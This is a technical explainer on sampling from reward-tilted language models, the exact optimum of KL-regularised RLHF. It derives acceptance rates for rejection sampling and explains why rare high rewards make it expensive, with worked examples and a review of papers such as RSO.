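# Rejection sampling from a reward-tilted language model, and why rare rewards defeat it

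## What is a reward-tilted language model?

A reward-tilted language model is an ordinary language model with the probability of each possible output multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with a score, called the reward. This makes high-reward outputs more common and low-reward outputs rarer, but each output's probability still depends on its original probability. The tilted model is the exact solution of the objective behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for fitting chatbots to human preferences. One can in principle sample from it without training, by generating outputs from the ordinary model and discarding most of them. Whether this is practical depends on how strongly the reward tilts the model and how rare high-reward outputs are.

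### Probabilities, rewards and the tilt

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a complete output y is the product of these step probabilities:

p0(y) = p0(y1) × p0(y2 | y1) × … × p0(yT | y1, …, yT−1)

If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it, the reply has probability 0.09. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes that because the next-token probabilities sum to one at each step, the probabilities of all complete outputs also sum to one. The prior is p0, the distribution over outputs for a given prompt before any reweighting.

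A reward r(y) is a number assigned to a complete output y. It might come from a program that checks a mathematical answer and returns 1 or 0, a learned model that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer, or an expert. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) gives the example of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note.

The tilted distribution combines the two:

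pi_beta(y) = p0(y) exp(beta r(y)) / Z

Z, the partition function, is the average of exp(beta r) under the prior. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. Beta is called the inverse temperature, a name from statistical physics, where the same formula describes how particles spread over energy levels. At beta = 0, every factor equals one and the prior is unchanged. As beta grows without limit, all the probability moves to the outputs with the highest reward among those the prior can produce.

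Z cancels when two outputs are compared, so the odds between them are their prior odds times exp(beta × the difference in their rewards). Adding a constant to every reward therefore changes nothing, and doubling every reward is the same as doubling beta. This means a value of beta can be interpreted only if the scale of the reward is known.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs: an ordinary one, a good one and an excellent one that the prior almost never produces.

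| Output | Prior | Reward | Prior × exp(5r) | Probability at beta 5 | Prior × exp(10r) | Probability at beta 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.399 | 0.900 | 0.024 |
| Good | 0.099 | 0.5 | 1.206 | 0.535 | 14.69 | 0.391 |
| Excellent | 0.001 | 1 | 0.148 | 0.066 | 22.03 | 0.586 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.254 | 1 | Z = 37.62 | 1 |

At beta 5 the excellent output gets a factor of about 148 but is still the least likely of the three, because the prior makes it 900 times less likely than the ordinary one. At beta 10 its factor is about 22,000, and it becomes the most likely. The average reward rises from 0.05 under the prior to 0.33 at beta 5 and 0.78 at beta 10.

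### The objective that the tilted distribution maximises

The exponential may look like an arbitrary choice of factor. It comes from a trade-off between earning reward and staying near the prior. The usual measure of distance here is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), the average log ratio between two distributions:

KL(q ‖ p0) = sum over y of q(y) log( q(y) / p0(y) )

The KL divergence of q from p0 is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p0 are the same. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A distribution that always returns the excellent output, whose prior probability is 0.001, has a KL divergence from the prior of log(1000), or about 6.9 nats.

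Now let q be any distribution over outputs, and score it by its expected reward minus a charge for divergence:

J(q) = E_q[r] − (1/beta) KL(q ‖ p0)

The charge is 1/beta units of reward per nat, so a large beta makes departures from the prior cheap. To find the best q, solve the definition of the tilted distribution for the prior, which gives p0(y) = Z pi_beta(y) exp(−beta r(y)), and put this into the KL divergence:

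KL(q ‖ p0) = KL(q ‖ pi_beta) + beta E_q[r] − log Z

Substituting that into J makes the expected rewards cancel, and what remains is

J(q) = (1/beta) [ log Z − KL(q ‖ pi_beta) ]

Since Z does not depend on q, maximising J means minimising the divergence between q and the tilted distribution. That divergence is zero when q = pi_beta and positive otherwise, so the tilted distribution is the unique maximiser, and the maximum is log Z / beta. Dymetman (2026) gives essentially this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. It uses no calculus, and the only fact it needs about KL divergence is the one about its minimum, as Dymetman (2026) stresses in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. The only condition is that Z be finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper bound.

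We can check this with the three outputs. At beta 5, the tilted distribution scores 0.163 and the unchanged prior scores 0.051. Always returning the excellent output scores −0.38, because its reward of 1 is less than the penalty of 1.38 (6.9 nats at 0.2 each). At beta 10, the penalty per nat halves to 0.1, and always returning the excellent output scores 0.31, still below the tilted distribution's 0.36.

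The tilted model also has the highest expected reward of any distribution at the same KL divergence from the prior, since a distribution with a higher reward would have a higher J. Varying beta therefore traces out the best available tradeoffs between reward and divergence. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) cites this property as the reason so many training methods aim at the tilted model.

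Wang and colleagues trace the tilted solution to information theory papers from 1966 and 1975. Control theorists reached the same form in the 2000s. According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently.

### The tilt as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The original model is the prior, the reward supplies evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior.

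To make this precise, they introduce a yes-or-no event, roughly "this output is as it should be", whose probability given the output y is exp(r(y)). The reward must therefore be zero or negative. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. By Bayes' rule, the distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive, is p0(y) exp(r(y)) / Z, where Z is the overall chance that a random output is inoffensive. This is the tilted distribution at beta = 1. For other values of beta, the evidence is proportional to exp(beta r), so a beta of 5 has the same effect as five independent judges all passing the output.

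If some rewards are positive, one can subtract the highest reward, r_max, from all of them so that no likelihood exceeds 1. This doesn't change the distribution, because the common factor cancels when dividing by Z. In the three-output example at beta 5, the likelihoods become about 0.007, 0.082 and 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also describes the strength of the KL penalty in terms of updating on evidence. A strong penalty corresponds to a modest update, while a vanishing one corresponds to treating the evidence as absolute truth.

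If the reward is a calibrated log probability, the tilted distribution is a posterior. If the reward is a preference score on an arbitrary scale, calling it "evidence" is closer to a figure of speech, and exponentiating it is a convention. Korbak and colleagues call exponentiation the standard approach and mention alternatives, such as removing every output that contains a curse word and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. They also concede that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters, which include beta.

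Choosing a target distribution and sampling from it are separate problems. A bad output can mean that the target was wrong or that the method missed the target. Rejection sampling draws exact samples from the target, so when it returns bad outputs too often, the fault lies in the prior, the reward or beta.

Papers define beta in two ways. Korbak and colleagues, Dymetman and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) write exp(r/beta), where beta is the coefficient on the KL penalty and a small value means a strong tilt. Wang and colleagues, Dandapanthula and colleagues and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) write exp(beta r), the convention used here, where beta is an inverse temperature. The two betas are reciprocals, so a KL coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to an inverse temperature of 10.

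### Why not simply take the best output?

If the reward measures what people want, it seems odd to return the excellent output only 59 percent of the time instead of always.

Tilting helps preserve qualities that the reward doesn't measure. Maximising expected reward alone leads to a model that puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, or on an arbitrary mixture of outputs if several tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They cite work on translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation in which training for reward alone made text less fluent and more repetitive. A tilted model resists this because two outputs with equal rewards keep their prior odds. If a reward checks only whether an answer is correct, tilting doesn't change how many times more likely a clear correct answer is than a garbled correct one. *Adversarial Training for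 Process Reward Models* (2025) shows the mechanism in a lemma, which states that the negative of the KL divergence equals the entropy of the new distribution plus the average log probability of its outputs under the prior. Entropy measures spread, so it favours diversity, while the average log probability favours text that is likely under the prior, which for a decent language model means fluent text.

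Diversity is useful when a user can draw several samples. Dymetman reviews evidence that models trained on right-or-wrong rewards often do better with one attempt but worse with many, sometimes falling below the model they started from. The tilt gives only limited protection against this, because an output's probability can be nonzero but very small. At beta 20, the ordinary output in the example keeps a probability of about two in a million. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the optimum gives every output nonzero probability, but this does not justify its conclusion that collapse cannot happen. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more accurate in saying that the KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

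A sceptic can reply that the reward should include fluency and diversity if people value them, and that the top-scoring output is then the right one to return. This seems correct in principle, at least for tasks with one right answer. Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for it in translation and summarisation, but point out that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that pooling many samples often works better than taking the single most likely answer.

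The sceptic's argument, however, needs a reward that is trustworthy for every output, and the rewards in use are mostly proxies that are easier to compute. Dandapanthula and colleagues study automated judges that agree with the true reward on typical outputs but badly overrate a few rare ones. Maximizing the judge's score selects those few. The tilted distribution also takes their rarity into account. An output with a prior probability of one in a million needs a reward advantage of 13.8/beta to become as likely as an output that the prior is nearly certain to produce. This advantage shrinks as beta grows, so the tilt gives real protection at small beta but very little at large beta. I think that is a reason to keep beta finite when the reward is doubtful, but not to prefer the tilt at every strength.

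### Why token-by-token generation fails

Ordinary sampling is cheap because the model supplies the probability of each next token. The tilted distribution has next-token probabilities too, but computing them means looking ahead. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call the target "non-causal" for this reason. The reward belongs to the complete output, so the right probability for the first token depends on everything that might follow it:

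pi_beta(next token | prefix) ∝ p0(next token | prefix) × average of exp(beta r) over the prior's completions of the extended prefix

Suppose that the ordinary output begins with the token "The" and that the good and excellent outputs both begin with "If". Under the prior, "If" has probability 0.1, and it leads to the good output 99 percent of the time and the excellent one 1 percent of the time. At beta 10, the average of exp(beta r) is therefore about 367 after "If", against 1 after "The", so the tilted probability of "If" is 36.7/37.6, or 0.976. This probability cannot be determined from the token alone, or reliably estimated from a small sample of completions, because the excellent output contributes 60 percent of the average after "If" and twenty sampled completions would miss it about four times in five.

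The sum can be done by hand for three outputs, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens, which is far too many to sum over. Z is the same kind of average taken before the first token, so it is just as infeasible to compute, and Zhao and colleagues note that each prompt has its own Z. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that exact averages for every prefix would make token-by-token sampling efficient again, but that computing them is typically intractable. A learned approximation, called a value function, introduces errors.

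The sums are easy in some special cases. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* uses a model in which each token depends only on the one before it and the reward is a sum of terms for neighbouring pairs. One can then compute the sums backwards from the end of the text, with a single matrix multiplication per position to account for all continuations. Modern language models condition on the whole preceding text, and a judgement such as "this proof is correct" does not break up into terms for neighbouring pairs, so this method does not apply.

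Drawing a complete output from the prior and evaluating exp(beta r) for it still take little compute. Rejection sampling needs only these two operations and an upper bound on the reward.

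## How does rejection sampling draw from the tilted model?

Rejection sampling generates complete outputs from the prior and keeps each one with a probability that rises with its reward. John von Neumann published the method in 1951 for probability distributions in general. For a reward-tilted language model it runs as follows:

1. Draw a complete output y from the prior. This is the proposal.
2. Compute its reward r(y).
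3. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
4. If u is below exp(beta (r(y) − r_max)), return y. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1.

Here r_max is the highest reward of any output the prior can produce for this prompt. Subtracting it keeps the threshold in step 4 from exceeding 1, as in the Bayesian reading, and means that an output with the top reward always passes.

### Why the accepted outputs follow the tilted distribution

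The chance that a given round proposes y and then accepts it is

p0(y) exp(beta (r(y) − r_max))

Summing this over all outputs gives the acceptance rate, the chance that a round accepts anything at all:

a = Z exp(−beta r_max)

Rounds are independent, so the probability of returning y is the first expression divided by the second. The factor exp(−beta r_max) cancels, leaving p0(y) exp(beta r(y)) / Z, which is the tilted distribution.

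None of the four steps uses Z, which appears only in the proof. The algorithm can still estimate Z, since Z equals the acceptance rate times exp(beta r_max). The same argument works for any nonnegative weight with a known upper bound, not only the exponential, and *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) uses rejection sampling in this general form as a primitive.

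### How many proposals it takes

Each round succeeds with probability a, so the number of proposals needed for one accepted output follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/a. The table shows the expected results of 10,000 proposals in the three-output example.

| Output | Proposals | Chance of passing at beta 5 | Accepted at beta 5 | Chance of passing at beta 10 | Accepted at beta 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
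| Ordinary | 9,000 | 0.0067 | 60.6 | 0.000045 | 0.4 |
| Good | 990 | 0.082 | 81.3 | 0.0067 | 6.7 |
| Excellent | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 151.9 | | 17.1 |

The acceptance rate is about 0.0152 at beta 5 and 0.00171 at beta 10, or 66 and 585 proposals per accepted output. The accepted outputs have the right proportions. At beta 5, 10 out of 151.9 are excellent, which is 6.6 percent and matches the tilted probability of the excellent output. The number of excellent outputs is ten at both betas, so raising beta only rejects more of the others.

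The number of proposals a run needs also varies a lot. At beta 5, half of all runs finish within 46 proposals, but about one in twenty needs more than 195. Proposals don't depend on each other, so a user with enough hardware can generate them in parallel, which shortens the wait without reducing the total computation.

Some papers leave out the division by Z when they give the expected number of proposals. In the notation used here, *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) puts the expected number of rejections at the maximum of exp(beta r), and *Q-Probe* (2024) puts the expected number of iterations at an upper bound on exp(beta r). In the example, these formulas give 148 proposals at beta 5 and about 22,000 at beta 10. The division is needed because adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the sampling, yet it multiplies these estimates by exp(beta).

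### What if the highest reward is unknown?

The algorithm needs r_max, and often nobody knows it. Suppose that we use some other number b in its place.

If b is too high by d, every output's chance of being accepted shrinks by the same factor, exp(−beta d). The accepted outputs still follow the tilted distribution exactly, but getting each one takes more proposals. In the example, using a bound of 1.5 instead of 1 raises the number of proposals at beta 10 from 585 to about 87,000. A bound can be too high even when the reward has an obvious ceiling, because r_max depends on the prompt. If the best answer the model can give to a hard question scores 0.6, a bound of 1 is valid but makes sampling 55 times slower at beta 10.

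If b is too low, the formula for the acceptance probability gives a value above 1 for outputs with rewards above b, so they always pass. The algorithm then samples from a tilted distribution in which every reward above b has been lowered to b. With a bound of 0.5 at beta 10, the good and excellent outputs both always pass. An accepted output now takes 9 proposals instead of 585, but the excellent output makes up 0.9 percent of accepted outputs instead of the correct 59 percent. Setting b too low is more dangerous than setting it too high, because the drop in proposals looks like an improvement in efficiency.

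In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) study the effect of a low bound and deliberately use one. They measure the resulting error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1. They prove that this distance is at most the total probability that the target assigns to outputs that break the bound. In the example, the actual distance is 0.576, just below the limit of 0.586.

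A low bound can also be harmless. In a toy test, Eikema and colleagues sample from one Poisson distribution (mean 11) using proposals from another (mean 10). The ratio of the two probabilities grows without limit, so no finite bound covers every outcome. They still get within a distance of 0.0001 of the target while accepting a quarter of the proposals, because the outcomes whose ratio exceeds the bound have almost no probability under the target. The error depends on how much of the target's probability lies on such outcomes, and a strong tilt puts a lot of it there.

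Their test on text falls between these cases. They wanted biographies only of scientists, half of them women, and drew proposals from a version of GPT-2 that Khalifa and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned towards this goal. With a bound low enough to accept one proposal in ten, 44.8 percent of the accepted biographies were of women, and the estimated distance from the target was 0.27. With a higher bound, which accepted one in a thousand, the share rose to 49.5 percent.

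A limit on the number of proposals adds another source of error, because a run may end with nothing accepted. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that the total error is at most the sum of two terms, one for outputs above the bound and one for runs that never accept. Raising the bound shrinks the first term and increases the second. In the example, with 64 proposals at beta 10, about 90 percent of runs accept nothing under the correct bound. With the bound of 0.5, almost every run accepts an output, but it is usually the wrong one.

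A reward has a valid bound if it comes from a program that returns 1 or 0, or if it is a log probability, which can't exceed zero. Dandapanthula and colleagues correct a model already optimised for an automated judge with an acceptance test whose weight cannot exceed a chosen limit. For its experiments, *Uniform Race* (2026) generates a fixed pool of answers to each maths problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and treats the pool as the whole prior. The largest weight in the pool is then known, but the samples are exact only for the pool, not for the language model that generated it.

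For a learned reward model on open-ended text, one usually has to estimate r_max from samples. The highest reward in a sample can be below the true maximum but never above it, so using it as the estimate can make the sampling inexact but not slower.

### Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization

The random acceptance test has mainly been used on language models to make training data. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses a problem with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. DPO is meant to estimate the tilted model, so the statistically right training data would be pairs drawn from that model, but the available pairs usually come from other models. The paper's method, RSO, uses rejection sampling to draw responses from an approximation of the tilted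 model, labels pairs of them with a reward model, and trains on those pairs.

They began with T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model fine-tuned on example responses, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model that compares two responses. To turn comparisons into a reward, they took the log odds that a response beats a baseline response from the same fine-tuned model. For each prompt they generated 64 candidates and kept 8. Their KL coefficient was 0.5, which corresponds to an inverse temperature of 2, so the weight of a response is the square of its odds of beating the baseline and has no upper limit. A response with a 90 percent chance of winning gets a weight of 81, and one with a 99 percent chance gets about 9,800.

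Their algorithm applies the acceptance test to each candidate, using the highest reward among the remaining candidates in place of r_max. It then removes the accepted candidates, recomputes the maximum and repeats until it has accepted 8.

The two main tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in dialogues from Anthropic's preference dataset. The table compares three sources of training pairs under the same DPO loss. The judge columns give the percentage of the trained model's outputs that a larger model, PaLM 2-L, rated above a reference text. The rater columns give the percentage that human raters chose as the best of three.

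| Training pairs | Reddit, judge | Reddit, raters | Dialogue, judge | Dialogue, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human-labelled pairs (DPO) | 67.7 | 21 | 24.0 | 15 |
| Fine-tuned model's responses, no acceptance test | 69.0 | 10 | 39.6 | 22 |
| Responses that passed the test (RSO) | 71.9 | 48 | 41.0 | 31 |

RSO scores highest in every column, but comparing it with DPO overstates the effect of the acceptance test. On dialogue, the judge's score rises by 17 points from DPO to RSO, and almost 16 of those come from using the model's own responses with reward-model labels. The acceptance test adds 1.4 points on dialogue and 2.9 on Reddit, where the human raters also saw a much larger difference. With an 11-billion-parameter model in place of T5-large, the test added 0.4 points on Reddit and 3.5 on dialogue.

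Liu and colleagues used the Reddit data to check whether the benefit comes simply from having 64 candidates. Training on pairs made from all 64 scored 68.8, no better than using 8 untested candidates. Arranging the 64 in a knockout tournament, so that better responses appear in more pairs, raised the score to 71.1. This is close to RSO's 71.9, which suggests that favouring high rewards matters more than the exact form of the test.

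In an appendix on computational efficiency, they count 64 generations and 67 reward-model comparisons per prompt, against 8 generations and 7 comparisons when sampling 8 responses without the test. They report that sampling and ranking took less than 10 percent of total training time. Both are done only once per prompt, while training may pass over the data several times, and the reward model produces just one token per comparison. All of this can run in parallel.

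### What the estimated maximum costs

Keeping 8 candidates out of 64 takes 8 proposals per accepted output, whatever the true acceptance rate is. Unlike an exact sampler, the algorithm guarantees this ratio, because each pass is certain to accept at least the top remaining candidate, even if all 64 are poor.

In the three-output example, 64 proposals contain the excellent output only 6 percent of the time. When it is absent, the algorithm sets the maximum at 0.5 or lower. At beta 10, the first response it accepts would be excellent about 6 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent under the tilted model. Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm samples from the tilted model as the number of candidates goes to infinity, but the error at 64 can still be large.

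Taking several responses from one pool adds a further bias. As the best candidates are removed, the maximum reward among those left falls, so weaker candidates are more likely to be accepted. Taking all 64 would select every candidate regardless of its reward.

Liu and colleagues also drew their proposals from a narrower distribution than the plain model's. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Their acceptance test doesn't correct for this, so even with infinitely many candidates they would be sampling from a tilted version of the narrower distribution.

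How much this matters depends on the strength of the tilt. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calculates that with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a gap of 1 between the reward of a typical response and the best one, the acceptance rate is about 0.00004. The paper warns that, with a fixed sampling budget, the samples may be far enough from the target distribution to make RSO worse than DPO. In its own experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model and the same coefficient, RSO did not do worse. It scored 2.25 against DPO's 2.15 on the reward model that served as ground truth, and GPT-4 preferred RSO on 36 of 100 prompts and DPO on 30, a difference that chance could easily produce. So an inexact sampler can still make useful training data, but good training results are poor evidence that it samples the tilted model.

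### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

Most papers on language models use "rejection sampling" to mean something else. In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert describes the common method, which is to generate several completions per prompt, rank them with a reward model, and fine-tune the language model on the top ones. He lists WebGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Llama 2 among the projects that use it. Lambert reserves "best-of-N" for returning the top completion without fine-tuning, but others use the terms interchangeably. For example, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) says that rejection sampling is "also known as best-of-N sampling".

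Once the candidates and their rewards are fixed, that recipe's selection is deterministic. It uses no beta and no bound on the reward, and it always takes N generations. Liu and colleagues point out that their algorithm turns into this kind of selection as the inverse temperature goes to infinity. The exact algorithm doesn't, because at infinite beta it would keep drawing until it found an output with reward r_max, however long that took, whereas best-of-N stops after N draws and returns the best one.

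The two meanings coincide when the reward is either 0 or 1 and the sampler keeps every output that scores 1. Eikema and colleagues give the example of requiring GPT-2's text to contain the word "Wikileaks". Discarding every text without the word is exact rejection sampling with a known bound, and it accepts about one text in 10,000.

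## How does the acceptance rate change as the inverse temperature grows?

At beta = 0 every proposal passes the acceptance test. As beta grows, the acceptance rate falls by ever smaller factors and finally levels off at the prior probability of the top reward. The whole curve follows from the formula a = Z exp(−beta r_max). Z is an average of exp(beta r) under the prior, and r_max is the same for every output, so the two exponentials combine into one:

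a(beta) = average under the prior of exp(−beta (r_max − r))

Liu and colleagues give the rate in this form, but their beta is the reciprocal of the one used here. An output's gap, r_max − r, is how far its reward falls below the maximum. As beta rises, outputs with no gap still contribute their full prior probability to the acceptance rate and all others contribute less, so the rate never increases.

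### The largest density ratio

The tilt multiplies an output's prior probability by the density ratio, exp(beta r) / Z. This ratio is largest for outputs with the top reward, where it is exp(beta r_max) / Z. That equals 1/a, so the expected number of proposals equals the largest density ratio.

In the three-output example at beta 5, the tilt raises the excellent output's probability from 0.001 to 0.0658, a factor of 66, which matches the 66 proposals needed per accepted output. The sampler draws excellent outputs only as often as the prior does, so it can raise their share only by rejecting other outputs.

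The same rule holds for any target and any source of proposals. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) describe von Neumann's method using an upper bound M on the density ratio. Each proposal is accepted with probability 1/M, and the chance that n proposals all fail is at most exp(−n/M). A 99 percent chance of at least one acceptance therefore takes about 4.6 M proposals, or about 2,700 at beta 10 in the example, where M is 585.

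### The slope

The logarithm of the acceptance rate is log Z − beta r_max. Differentiating log Z with respect to beta gives the average of r exp(beta r) under the prior, divided by Z, and this is the mean reward under the tilted distribution. So

slope of log a = −(r_max − mean reward under pi_beta)

As beta grows, the acceptance rate falls quickly while typical accepted outputs are much worse than the best output, and slowly once they are nearly as good. In the example, the mean gap in reward between accepted outputs and the best output is 0.95 at beta 0, 0.67 at beta 5 and 0.22 at beta 10. Adding 0.1 to beta raises the expected number of proposals by about 7 percent at beta 5 and 2 percent at beta 10.

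The slope can only get flatter as beta grows, because the tilted mean reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution, and a variance is never negative. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a related identity for the average of any quantity g, such as how often a model agrees with the user. Tilting changes that average by the covariance of g and exp(beta r) under the prior, divided by Z. When g is the reward, the identity shows that tilting at beta 5 raises the mean reward by 0.283, from 0.050 to 0.333.

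The formula also shows that raising beta in stages does not reduce the total number of draws from the prior. If the proposals come from the tilted distribution at one inverse temperature and the target is at a higher one, the acceptance rate is a(higher beta) / a(lower beta). Going from beta 5 to beta 10 in the example takes only 8.9 proposals per accepted output. But each proposal is an accepted output from the beta 5 sampler, which takes 66 draws from the prior to produce, so the total is still 585 draws.

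*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with an acceptance rate of 0.00004. As a remedy, it proposes dividing the path from prior to target into steps, 11 in this case, each with an acceptance rate of about 0.4. The product of the 11 rates is still 0.00004, so the steps save work only if the proposals come from a source that takes less computation than the earlier steps, such as a model trained on their output.

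### KL divergence and shortfall

The cost of a sample divides into two parts. The log density ratio of an output is beta r − log Z, and the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the prior is the average of this under the tilted distribution:

KL(pi_beta ‖ p0) = beta × (mean reward under pi_beta) − log Z

Since −log a is beta r_max − log Z, subtracting one from the other gives

−log a = KL(pi_beta ‖ p0) + beta × (r_max − mean reward under pi_beta)

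The second term, the shortfall, is beta times the mean gap of an accepted output. The table shows both terms in nats for the three-output example. Its last column gives exp(beta), the estimate that leaves out Z.

| Beta | Mean reward | KL | Shortfall | −log a | Proposals, 1/a | exp(beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.921 | 0.936 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.854 | 3.333 | 4.187 | 66 | 148 |
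| 10 | 0.781 | 4.180 | 2.192 | 6.372 | 585 | 22,026 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 6.858 | 0.045 | 6.903 | 996 | 485 million |
| Limit | 1 | 6.908 | 0 | 6.908 | 1,000 | no limit |

At beta 5, shortfall accounts for four fifths of the negative log acceptance rate. A weak tilt barely changes the distribution of outputs, but the sampler still has to reject most ordinary outputs so that the rare excellent ones appear in the correct proportion. By beta 20, almost every accepted output has the top reward, and KL divergence accounts for nearly all of the negative log acceptance rate.

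Counting the random number u as part of the sample shows where the shortfall comes from. Each proposal is then a pair (y, u), and the acceptance test is a yes-or-no condition on the pair. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) study yes-or-no conditions on text, such as containing certain strings, and show that −log of the acceptance rate equals the KL divergence between the proposals that meet the condition and all proposals. For the pairs, this divergence is the sum of two terms. The first is the KL term, which arises because accepted outputs differ from ordinary ones. The second is the shortfall, which arises because an output with a gap is accepted only if u is below exp(−beta × gap), and it equals the average of beta × gap over accepted outputs.

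Neither term is negative, so the expected number of proposals is at least exp(KL). The same lower bound holds for any target, because the largest density ratio is at least the exponential of the average log ratio. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* reports, citing Anthropic's early work on an assistant, that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, can take a model to a KL divergence above 25 from its starting point. If that figure is in nats, exact rejection sampling from the starting model would need more than 70 billion proposals on average to produce one output distributed like the trained model's.

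### Where the rate levels off

Outputs with the top reward are always accepted, so the acceptance rate is never below p, their total prior probability. The contribution from all other outputs shrinks towards zero as beta grows, so the rate approaches p. In the example, this limit is 0.001, or 1,000 proposals per accepted output on average.

The acceptance rate begins to level off when top-reward outputs make up most of the accepted ones. The good output contributes 0.099 × exp(−beta/2) to the acceptance rate and the excellent one contributes 0.001, so the two contributions are equal at a beta of about 9.2. Raising beta beyond 20 increases the expected number of proposals per accepted output by less than half a percent. It also barely changes the target, which is already close to its limit, the prior restricted to outputs with the top reward.

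In this limit the shortfall is zero and the KL divergence is −log p, so the split reduces to Kim and colleagues' result for yes-or-no conditions. They also note that the restricted prior has the smallest KL divergence from the original model of any distribution that always meets the condition. So any model that returns only top-reward outputs has a KL divergence of at least −log p nats from the prior, however it was produced.

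The limit is above zero because a language model with a maximum output length has finitely many outputs, so at least one of them has the top reward and a positive prior probability. If rewards vary continuously up to r_max, the rate falls towards zero, though perhaps slowly. For a reward spread evenly between 0 and 1, the acceptance rate is (1 − exp(−beta)) / beta, so one accepted sample takes about 10 proposals on average at beta 10 and 100 at beta 100.

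### The estimate exp(−beta r_max) is a worst case

If we leave out Z, we estimate the acceptance rate as exp(−beta r_max). With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and beta = 10, this estimate implies about 22,000 proposals per accepted sample, but only about 10 are needed on average. When no reward is negative, Z is at least 1, so the estimate is a lower bound on the acceptance rate. It is exact only when Z = 1.

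A lemma in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives the corresponding range for the density ratio, from exp(−beta) to exp(beta). The range has to hold for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. The ratio comes near exp(beta) only if the prior puts nearly all its probability on outputs with a reward near zero and the tilt is weak enough that the remaining outputs add little to Z. For a top reward of 1, the second condition means that p × exp(beta) is well below 1.

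The three-output prior is close to this situation when beta is small, since 90 percent of its outputs have a reward of zero. At beta 1 the estimate is only 7 percent too high, but by beta 10 it is too high by a factor of 38, which is the value of Z. With a smaller p and no rewards between the extremes, the estimate would stay accurate up to a much larger beta, which is why needle rewards are hard for rejection sampling.

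A tighter limit uses the prior's mean reward. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so

a ≥ exp(−beta × (r_max − mean reward under the prior))

For the example, this allows up to 115 proposals at beta 5 and 13,300 at beta 10, still more than the actual 66 and 585. The figure of 0.00004 from *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* has this form. It is based on taking the average of exp(beta r) to be its value for a typical output, which holds if all but a negligible share of outputs have about the same reward. If rewards vary substantially, the outputs with above-average rewards raise Z, and the true acceptance rate is higher.

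### Normally distributed rewards

A graded reward, with many levels between typical and best, gives a better idea of the ordinary cost. Suppose that rewards under the prior follow a normal distribution, cut off at 5 standard deviations above the mean. Let x be an output's reward in standard deviations from the mean, and choose beta so that exp(beta r) is proportional to exp(3x). Ignoring the cut-off for now, multiplying the normal density by this factor and completing the square gives

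exp(−x²/2) × exp(3x) = exp(4.5) × exp(−(x − 3)²/2)

The tilted rewards are again normal, with the same spread, but their mean is 3 standard deviations higher. Z is exp(4.5). The top reward is x = 5, where exp(3x) is exp(15), so the acceptance rate is exp(4.5 − 15) = exp(−10.5), or about one acceptance per 36,000 proposals. Of the 10.5 nats in the exponent, the KL divergence accounts for 4.5 and the shortfall for 6, because beta is 3 in these units and the tilted mean is 2 standard deviations below the top reward.

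The cut-off changes this only slightly. It removes the part of the tilted distribution more than 2 standard deviations above its centre, about 2.3 percent, which lowers Z by the same percentage and brings the number of proposals needed to about 37,000. It also lowers the tilted mean to 2.94 standard deviations. Raising the mean back to exactly 3 requires a slightly larger beta and about 42,000 proposals.

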